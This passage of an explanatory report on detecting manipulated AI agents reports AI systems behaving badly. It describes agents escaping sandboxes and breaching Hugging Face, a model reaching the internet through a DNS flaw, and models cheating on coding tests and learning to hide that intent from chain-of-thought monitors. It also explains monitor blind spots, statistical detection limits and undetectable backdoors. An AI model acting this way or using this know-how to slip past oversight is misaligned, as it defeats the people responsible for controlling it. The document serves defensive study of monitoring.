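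For this traffic, NDTV Profit reports that the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more text. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would limit how long an agent can work unreviewed during a long turn. Diario TI reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version in July and August 2026 and found gaps in its coverage, and that OpenAI says it has since closed most of them.

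A flag from the reviewer starts a fuller investigation at layer 2. In a cybersecurity evaluation, for example, an apparent attack may be the agent's assigned task. An investigating agent can look up the purpose of the evaluation, read the monitored agent's full history, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for events that may need intervention, such as an agent escaping its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it works. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers may want to study even if it poses no immediate danger.

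Even a thorough investigation of the transcript can't find an event that the transcript leaves out. For sensitive work, layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and information from previous incidents. Like AgentSight, it can reveal a mismatch, such as a connection to an outside server in the network log when the transcript shows only file edits.

The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. Where paging is switched on, high-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. OpenAI still can't page people around the clock for most workloads because of false alarms. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically.

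### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an operator has 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are manipulated. Its probes flag 98% of the manipulated sessions and 5% of the normal ones. The reviewer escalates 90% of the manipulated sessions that reach it and 4% of the normal ones. The investigating agent then escalates 90% of the manipulated sessions it receives and 10% of the normal ones.

| Stage | Manipulated sessions left | Normal sessions left |
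|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 99,900 |
| After the probes | 98 | 4,995 |
| After the reviewer | 88 | 200 |
| After the investigating agent | 79 | 20 |

The overall detection rate is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 79%. The false-alarm rate falls from 5% after the probes to 0.2% after the reviewer and 0.02% at the end, so the responders receive about 20 false alarms instead of nearly 5,000.

The reviewer reads about 5,100 flagged sessions. If it also reads a 5% sample of the unflagged ones, that adds about 4,700 sessions and almost doubles its work, but it still reads less than a tenth of all traffic.

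Each layer also loses some manipulated sessions. In this example, the probes miss two, the reviewer dismisses about ten and the investigating agent dismisses about nine. To detect 95% overall, each of the three layers would have to pass on about 98.3% of the manipulated sessions it receives. Adding a fourth layer that passes on 90% would lower the overall detection rate to 71%, although it would probably remove more false alarms. The random sample does little to offset these losses, since on average it would catch only one in 20 of the sessions that the probes missed.

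A safeguard that works alongside the monitor, instead of further down the same sequence, can only add protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes monitoring as one of several safeguards used together, including sandboxes and software that blocks actions. If a policy engine blocked the harmful action in half of the manipulated sessions and the monitor independently caught 79%, about 10% (0.50 × 0.21) would escape both.

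These rates are invented, because OpenAI's description of its system gives no detection rates. The company does report that monitors based on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on the related models GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. It acknowledges that this was partly because it had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol.

### Two incidents as tests of monitoring

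In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI research model bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active in those evaluations, so they could not have detected this activity, however accurate they were.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour through its strengthened monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. An alert that took ten times as long would still have been early enough to be useful.

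But the replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, made after it knew what had happened, and nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had expanded the system in response to this incident, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be. It also can't show whether staff would have recognised the alert as serious and acted on it in time.

A live case provides better evidence. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI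 then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

In this case the monitor, the alert and the human response all worked on an unstaged event. The violation was relatively clear, since a model in an isolated environment has no legitimate reason to reach the internet. One success is not enough to estimate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many violations the system missed. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. Comparing models is also difficult, because users and tasks change.

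To estimate a detection rate, an operator needs sessions it already knows contain misbehaviour. OpenAI produces some with auditing agents, which alter tasks and environments to provoke misbehaviour and adapt their next attempts to the model's response. The company can then test whether its safeguards would catch this misbehaviour. The resulting rate would apply to misbehaviour that the auditors can provoke, which may differ from misbehaviour in ordinary use.

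Outside evaluators may provide more independent evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. The reports are still to come.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes such assessments, starting with three claims for evaluators to test. Monitors should cover every internal use of a model, be able to detect a model that runs without authorisation, and be trustworthy themselves. The first claim did not hold in the July incident, and the replay provides some evidence only for the second.

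### Blind spots that reviewers share

monika_j and Hobbhahn point out that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A reviewer from the same family as the agent has probably learned from much of the same data, so it may make the same mistakes. If the refund agent misreads the glare in a photo as a crack in a kettle, a reviewer built on the same model may see a crack too, and conclude that the refund was justified.

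Shared mistakes also reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose a retailer uses two reviewers that each miss 10% of manipulated sessions, and investigates if either one objects. Both will miss 1% of these sessions (0.10 × 0.10) if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if their mistakes are identical. Using a model from another developer may help, but models from different developers can still share weaknesses. The retailer can measure the overlap by giving both reviewers the same set of sessions with known answers and counting the ones that both get wrong.

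Reviewers also read text that an attacker may have influenced, so an operator should not treat their approval as proof that a session was sound. The chain of thought is not always reliable evidence either. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

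### What carries over to a manipulated agent

The agents in both incidents departed from their instructions without any reported outside manipulation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed the July agents to target Hugging Face.

Part of this evidence applies whatever causes an agent to leave its sandbox. If an attacker manipulated the agent into leaving, the network log would show much the same kind of connection as in September, the investigating agent could reconstruct the events in the same way, and the alert could reach the same people.

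The evidence is weaker for manipulation that changes the agent's instructions. When an agent breaks the rules unprompted, its actions conflict with the instructions in its trace, and a reviewer can notice the conflict. The refund agent with the edited guidance is following its instructions, so its trace shows no such conflict. It also isn't concealing anything, so there is no deception for a probe to detect. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's reviewer sees the same context the agent had when it acted. This helps the reviewer interpret the agent's choices, but for the refund agent that context would include the edited guidance.

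To catch the edit, the retailer needs to compare the trace with records from elsewhere, as OpenAI's layer 3 does. A $38 refund would look normal in network logs, but the prompt's hash would no longer match that of the approved version. A short program could compare the hashes at the start of every session and find the edit before the agent decided any refunds.

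## What explainability requirements add

A mismatched hash shows the retailer that somebody changed the refund agent's prompt, but it doesn't show which refunds the agent issued because of the change. To find that out, staff need explanations of individual decisions. Lawmakers, security agencies and software companies want AI systems to be explainable, but they use the word to mean at least three different things.

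### Records, reasons and alerts

Explainability can mean a record from which an investigator can reconstruct a decision, the agent's account of why it acted (in its chain of thought or in a note to a clerk), or the monitor's account of why it raised an alert. The case of the $38 kettle refund shows how much these differ. The agent paid it under guidance that someone had loosened from "obvious" to "likely".

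A full record includes the edited guidance, the customer's message, the photo and the tool results, so an investigator can replay the session under the approved guidance. The replay uses the stored tool results to avoid paying the customer twice. Because a language model can act differently on identical input, the investigator runs each version 20 times. If the agent pays in 18 runs with the edited text and in 3 with the approved text, the wording almost certainly made the difference. Most replays would be less revealing, because the edit changes the outcome of only a few sessions.

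The agent's account might read "guidance allows payment for a likely fault, and the kettle switches itself off". That is honest and reveals the edit to any reader who remembers the approved wording. But the account might instead read "kettle faulty, photo attached", which fits both the approved and the edited wording. Neither account would show whether anyone had approved the guidance, because the agent has no information about that.

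The Markov chain from the earlier example would not flag this session, so there would be no flag to explain. It does flag sessions in which the agent pays without checking a photo, and those flags can be explained exactly. Of the total score of 4.62, the payment straight after the lookup contributes 4.61 and the lookup itself 0.01. Mahalanobis distance is harder to break down because it scores the values in combination. A reviewer model's reasons are generated text, like the agent's, and may not reflect what led to the verdict.

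### Which agents the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act legally requires parts of this, mostly for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The first, based on product safety, covers a system that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the laws in the AI Act's Annex I, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second covers systems with uses listed in Annex III. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Latvia's central bank, lists the Annex III areas as biometrics,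 critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

A system used in one of those areas is not automatically high-risk. *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains that Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or improve the result of work a person has already completed. According to the text of Article 6 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the exemption never applies to an Annex III system that profiles people, and a provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment.

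Deciding whether a shop should refund a kettle is not among the listed uses, so the refund agent is probably not high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, an agent that decided whether to grant someone public benefits would be high-risk.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the classification depends on the provider's intended use. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider that presents an agent as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, will count as intending those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A retailer that used its refund agent to sort job applications would change the agent's intended purpose and could take on the provider's duties. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft also addresses agents whose linked actions serve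 a high-risk purpose, so splitting the sorting among several agents would probably not avoid those duties.

The Commission accepted comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. For uses in Annex III, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For systems in regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028, a year later than before. A system already on the market generally comes under the rules only if its design later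 changes significantly. The Omnibus also moved the cut-off for this exception to the new dates, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

### What the Act will require

*Article 12*, on the European Commission's site, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations that present a risk and any "substantial modification". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An unauthorised prompt edit could meet that definition, although a change of one word might not.

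Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, tool calls or reasoning. It specifies minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. This gives a provider only a weak argument that an agent's log can comply without the prompt, because a log without the prompt, or at least its hash, could miss a modification that it is supposed to help identify.

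Article 13 concerns the instructions a provider gives to a deployer, the organisation using the system. Where applicable, these must cover the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, and how to interpret that output. They must describe any changes the provider planned at the time of the original assessment, which would help a deployer recognise an unplanned change. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect and read the logs. Because of the words "where applicable", the article does not clearly oblige a provider to build an explanation feature that the system lacks.

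Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to addressing manipulation. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no required detection rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that the clerks have a stop button, but finding out whether they notice that "obvious" has become "likely" would take an experiment.

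Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If someone began corrupting an agent's feedback seven months ago, a deployer that kept logs for only six months would have none from before the corruption began.

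Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. A recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* page describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the system's output.

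It is not entirely clear when this right begins. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections.

Article 86 would help detect manipulation only when it makes an agent stricter. If someone tightened a benefits agent's guidance without permission, rejected applicants could ask why, and a cluster of similar answers might expose the change. People who received extra payments because the guidance had been loosened would have no reason to complain. The edit to the refund agent likewise makes it more generous.

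Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, while agents act largely independently of people. The criticism is persuasive, because a right to override each payment means little when the refund agent pays a claim that nobody reviews. However, Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's autonomy, so regulators could demand more than a person with the power to stop the agent.

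### Guidance written for agents

The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners is more specific than the Act but has no legal force. It recommends that developers log an agent's actions and decision-making by default, use interpretability tools, and require the agent to show where the key parts of a response came from. It also recommends that operators flag discrepancies between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour, and use several independent monitoring systems to check its reports against system logs.

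The guidance also recommends comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved specification before the agent acts, much as the retailer could compare prompt hashes. The agencies acknowledge that agents are hard to explain. Long chains of reasoning produce very large logs that are often repetitive and loosely structured, and a decision spread across several agents may have no single identifiable cause.

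### How an explanation could help detection

The simplest use of an agent's explanation is to compare it with what the agent did. If the agent writes "photo shows a cracked base" but the trace contains no call to open a photo, the note is false, whatever the reason. A short program can check this, and it can also check the stated source of a refund amount.

Explanations can also help locate a change. Suppose the retailer requires the agent to quote the part of the guidance that justifies each payment. Before the edit, all of the roughly 50 unreviewed payments a day quote the word "obvious". Afterwards, some or all of the 60 quote "likely". The total could reach 60 by chance on an ordinary day, but an investigator can notice a new quotation without statistics. The investigator can then find the first session that quotes "likely" and check the logs from that date, which may show who made the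 edit. This only works if the agent quotes its instructions accurately.

Third, reasons help a reviewer decide what to do with an alert. If approvals have risen and the agent's notes mostly concern one model of kettle, a call to the supplier may resolve the alert. If the extra payments cover many products and the notes cite an unfamiliar rule, the reviewer has grounds to escalate. The reviewer may need to know the business well, though. Srikumar and Nguyen make this point about a bank, where a reviewer must distinguish a defensible judgement about a new client from a discriminatory one.

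### Does the chain of thought show what drove the answer?

These uses depend on how accurate the agent's account is. A chain of thought appears to show directly how the model reached its decision, and researchers call it faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, averaged across six types of hint.

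One type of hint resembled a planted message. It consisted of a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, followed by the answer. Claude acknowledged using this information in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%.

The researchers also trained a model in six artificial environments where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

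These results seem to make an agent's reasoning a poor place to look for a forged permission, but they come from simple hints. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so its chain of thought has little need to mention the hint. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) tested hints that required real work to decode, and the models almost always wrote out the steps. A manipulation that forces an agent to plan something complicated is therefore more likely to leave visible reasoning. Changing "obvious" to "likely" requires no such planning, so it is closer to the simple hints.

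Reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models thousands of paired questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models repeatedly answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened for 13% of pairs with GPT-4o mini and 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet using extended thinking. Each argument could pass a review by itself, and the researchers found the fault only by comparing the two.

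The percentages apply to particular models, and the reasoning of newer models is not necessarily easier to read. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable. A retailer that replaces its agent's model should remeasure how much the reasoning reveals. Some developers give customers only a summary of the chain of thought, which may leave the retailer with less to measure.

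### Do explanations make people better at noticing errors?

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if it improves somebody's judgement. Experiments on people working with AI advice give mixed results, and in several of them explanations made people trust the advice more without helping them tell good advice from bad.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether or not they were correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

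Explanations can even make mistakes harder to spot. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a statistical model. Participants who could see how the model calculated its prediction were worse at correcting its large errors than those who could not, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

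A wrong explanation can make people's judgments less accurate than no explanation at all. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 people judge factual claims. Accuracy was 59% without help and 74% with a language model's explanation. When the explanation was wrong, however, accuracy fell to 35%, compared with 49% for people who judged the same claims without help. Showing arguments both for and against a claim reduced over-reliance on wrong explanations, but overall it worked no better than showing retrieved passages.

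*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) reports more encouraging results. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people used AI advice to solve mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the advice much easier to check. This suggests giving the clerk a link to the photo and the relevant line of the approved guidance, which she can check in seconds, rather than a paragraph of fluent reasoning.

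None of these experiments involved people looking for manipulated agents, so a retailer would have to run its own. Suppose its clerks review 100 altered sessions and 100 normal ones. Without explanations, they flag 60 of the altered sessions and 10 of the normal ones. With explanations, they flag 45 and 5. Halving the false alarms looks like progress, but the clerks may simply have become readier to approve. Signal detection theory separates the two effects with the measure

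d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The result is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 without explanations and −0.13 + 1.64 = 1.51 with them. The clerks distinguish altered sessions from normal ones no better than before, and they now miss 55 instead of 40. A survey asking whether they felt more confident would not have revealed this.

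### What an imperfect explanation can still expose

Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring reply that an agent's explanation doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Even a false explanation can give a monitor useful information whenever it contradicts the record, another explanation or the approved guidance.

Experiments support this. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared monitors across 24 test environments and found that access to the chain of thought usually helped substantially,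 and that longer reasoning tended to help more.

Repetition also favours the defender. Suppose the refund agent's reasoning mentions the altered wording in only 25% of the sessions that the edit affects, a figure borrowed from Claude's average in the hint experiment. With ten such sessions a day, the chance that at least one mentions it is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94%

The chance stays at 25% for a forged approval in a single session. The higher figure assumes that something reads every session and recognises the wording, and that the sessions are independent. The sessions may not be independent, because a model that leaves out a reason once may leave it out every time.

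An explanation that raises no suspicion is much weaker evidence than one that does. In the hint experiments, the chain of thought often looked sound even when it left out the real cause. Before dismissing an alert, a reviewer should therefore check the order record or the approval log rather than rely on the agent's account of them.

The usefulness of explanations also depends on how developers use them in training. When Baker and colleagues penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it eventually learned to cheat without revealing the intention. A retailer could accidentally cause something similar if it asked clerks to rate the agent's explanations and then trained the agent on the ratings. The explanations would probably become more reassuring, and the clerks would have less information when something was wrong.

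## Why subtle manipulation is hard to detect statistically

If nothing in the refund agent's explanations looks unusual, the retailer can still count how many refunds it pays without review, to whom and for how much. This works well for detecting large changes. In the earlier CUSUM example, a jump in automatic approvals from 5% to 20% took about 99 decisions to detect. Small changes take far longer, and better software can reduce the delay only so much, because normal and altered behaviour overlap almost completely.

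### A limit on every detector

Let P be the probability distribution of what the monitor records when the agent behaves normally, and Q the distribution after an alteration. Any detector, however it works, divides the possible records into those that raise an alert and those that don't. If A is the set that raises an alert, the false-alarm rate is P(A) and the detection rate is Q(A). Therefore

detection rate − false-alarm rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

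where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of records. The inequality follows directly from this definition, because A is one of those sets. When the records fall into separate categories, the distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no record can occur under both.

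A detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate only if it flags records that the alteration makes more common. The total variation distance is the sum of that extra probability over all such records. Once the detector flags all of them, flagging more raises the false-alarm rate at least as much as the detection rate.

Suppose the monitor records only whether the agent paid without review, and the edit from "obvious" to "likely" raises the share of decisions in which it does so from 5% to 6%. For one decision, the total variation distance between the agent's behavior with and without the edit is ½ × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01. A detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most this distance, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect the edit at most 2% of the time from one decision.

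*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper about the people who rate model outputs, states the same limit as Le Cam's lemma: the false-alarm rate and the share of missed cases add up to at least 1 − TV. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) applies the lemma to detecting machine-written text. The best rule raises an alert whenever the record is at least as likely under Q as under P. A defender can rarely use this rule because it requires knowing Q, so real detectors usually have a higher total error than the minimum.

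The limit also depends on what the monitor records. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves, for models that rank company shares, that a monitor that sees only a model's scores can't do better than the total variation distance of the full data allows. This holds for any summary of the data, because a rule that uses the summary is also a rule about the data behind it. Recording more can raise the limit. For example, if the refund agent's record includes the prompt's hash, the normal and altered records never match, so the distance is 1, its maximum.

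### How evidence builds up

A small change is almost impossible to detect from one decision but easier to detect from a thousand. Suppose a subtler edit raises the retailer's automatic approvals from 5.0% to 5.5%, or from 50 to 55 a day on average. The distance between normal and altered behavior is only 0.005 for one decision, but about 0.28 for the total of a day's independent decisions. The best rule for a single day raises an alert at 53 or more automatic approvals. It would detect the edit on about 63% of altered days, but would also raise a false alarm on about 35% of normal days.

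The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how fast evidence accumulates:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x))

This is the average amount that one decision adds to the CUSUM total after the change. The alarm sounds when the total reaches the threshold h, so the delay is roughly h/D. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in these terms, with each observation supplying some evidence and the operator's tolerance for false alarms setting how much the detector needs. For that paper's task, noticing when a model starts to make things up, the estimated divergence was about 3.5 per token. For the refund agent it is

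D = 0.055 × ln(0.055/0.050) + 0.945 × ln(0.945/0.950) = 0.000255

With the same threshold as before, h = ln(1,000,000) = 13.8, the delay is 13.8/0.000255, or about 54,000 decisions. At 1,000 requests a day, that is about 54 days.

| Automatic approvals after the change | Divergence per decision | Delay in decisions | Extra refunds before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.140 | 99 | 15 |
| 6% | 0.00099 | 13,900 | 140 |
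| 5.5% | 0.000255 | 54,000 | 270 |

For small changes, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change. Halving the change therefore makes the delay before the alarm about four times as long. The retailer loses less per day, but the total extra refunds before the alarm about double.

A better detector can't remove this problem. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, recounts that in 1971 he asked which procedure has the shortest worst-case delay for a given average time between false alarms. He showed that CUSUM is nearly the best possible when false alarms are very rare. Later work proved CUSUM exactly optimal for his version of the problem, according to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023).

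The estimate of 54,000 decisions, though, assumes a threshold that is overcautious for such a faint change. Setting h to ln(1,000,000) guarantees an average of at least a million normal decisions between false alarms, but a standard approximation, which treats the CUSUM total as a continuous random walk, gives an average near four billion. A retailer that accepts an average of one million could lower h to about 5.6, which would cut the delay to about 18,000 decisions, or 18 days.

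Both estimates make the same assumptions as the earlier CUSUM example, including known approval rates and independent decisions. The rates are hard to know precisely. If the true normal rate were above 5.25%, the total would climb without any manipulation. To estimate the normal rate to within a quarter of a percentage point with 95% confidence, the retailer needs about 29,000 manipulation-free decisions, which is a month's work for the agent.

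### What a better feature can do

The delay is so long partly because the overall approval rate dilutes the change. Suppose all five extra refunds a day go to customers with new accounts, who make 100 of the 1,000 daily requests. Within that group, automatic approvals double from 5% to 10%, and the divergence is

0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) = 0.0207

The delay falls to 13.8/0.0207, or about 670 decisions in the group. That takes a week instead of 54 days, and the retailer pays out about 33 extra refunds instead of 270.

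The retailer doesn't know in advance which group to watch, but it can watch many. If it divides its requests in 50 different ways, by account age, product, region and so on, it has to raise the threshold h to keep the overall number of false alarms down. Adding ln 50 = 3.9 is enough, and the delay for the new accounts rises only to about 860 decisions, or nine days. Watching more groups doesn't help against an alteration that affects every group equally.

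### Why agents are harder than this model

The calculation treats the agent's work as a long series of similar, independent decisions. Most agents do more varied work than the refund agent, but even its requests vary enough to produce false signals. Suppose small appliances make up 20% of requests, and the agent automatically approves 13% of those and 3% of all others. The overall approval rate is 5%. If a sale raises the appliances' share to 25%, the overall rate rises to 5.5%, although the agent treats each kind of product as before. Separate baselines for appliances and other products would remove this false signal, but only if the retailer thinks to separate them.

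Decisions also depend on each other. If each broken batch brings in five near-identical requests and the agent decides them all the same way, 1,000 decisions contain about as much evidence as 200 independent ones. The dependence is stronger within a session, because each step uses the result of the last. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the delay formula can still hold when observations are dependent if the average evidence per observation settles to a constant. An agent whose tasks keep changing may never meet that condition. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in how each observation depends on the earlier ones. This suits agents better, but requires the operator to model the dependence.

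Legitimate updates also change a model's baseline behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies of such changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. None of the reviewed studies reports the smallest change its method could detect.

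A retailer that rents a model may therefore get a different one without noticing. Even if the supplier announces every update, the retailer has to estimate the normal rate again each time. With monthly updates, it would finish collecting its 29,000 decisions just as the next version arrived, leaving no time for a test that needs another 18 or 54 days.

A baseline that updates automatically has the opposite problem. Suppose corrupted feedback raises the refund agent's approval rate by 0.1 percentage points a week, so that it doubles from 5% to 10% in 50 weeks. A baseline that averages the last 30 days, like Boomi's, lags the current rate by only about 15 days, so the two never differ by more than about 0.2 points.

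Narajala and Narayan recommend regularly retraining the monitor on new data, with analysts checking the anomalies it flags. This is reasonable for legitimate drift, but the monitor also learns to treat whatever the analysts miss as normal. Nobody has much evidence on how often this happens. Baek and colleagues found that the experiments they examined covered persistent and long-horizon threats less than short attacks.

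### Alterations that act only in rare conditions

An alteration can also leave nearly all behaviour unchanged. Suppose the altered refund agent approves any claim with a certain feature, and only one request in 20,000 has it. If the agent treats every other request as before, the total variation distance for one session is at most 1/20,000. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen requests has about a 5% chance of including at least one with the feature. For a 95% chance, the retailer would need to test about 60,000 requests.

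A backdoor is a hidden condition that changes a model's behaviour for someone who knows about it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications, but this check will miss behaviour that appears only on very rare applications.

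Their main theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, though nobody has proved it. Under this assumption, for any training procedure, a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored classifier that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the original by querying it. Without the trainer's secret key, such an algorithm can't find even one input on which the two classifiers differ.

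A stronger theorem covers inspectors who can read the whole model, including its weights and training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer trained with Random Fourier Features, and it assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.

These theorems describe a different obstacle from the total variation bound. When the refund agent has made too few decisions, its approval counts don't contain enough evidence to detect manipulation, however much computing power the retailer has. Evidence of the classifier's backdoor may exist, but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

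Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor. That is fair for classifiers, but the theorems don't show that manipulation of deployed agents is undetectable. They concern models that sort inputs into categories, whereas an agent acts over many steps and leaves effects in other systems. The attacker must also control the model's training or replace the finished model, and an employee who can edit only a prompt can do neither. The researchers describe the stronger theorem as a proof of concept, partly because developers normally keep training a network after the stage at which this backdoor is inserted. The theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist, but a particular backdoor may still be detectable.

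Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, identifies a case that the theorems leave out, in which the attacker can only add misleading examples to the model's training data. The attack fails if the hidden rule is too hard to learn from the labels on those examples. If a training process can learn the rule, a defender with full access to the model can learn it too, from no more labelled examples than the attacker used.

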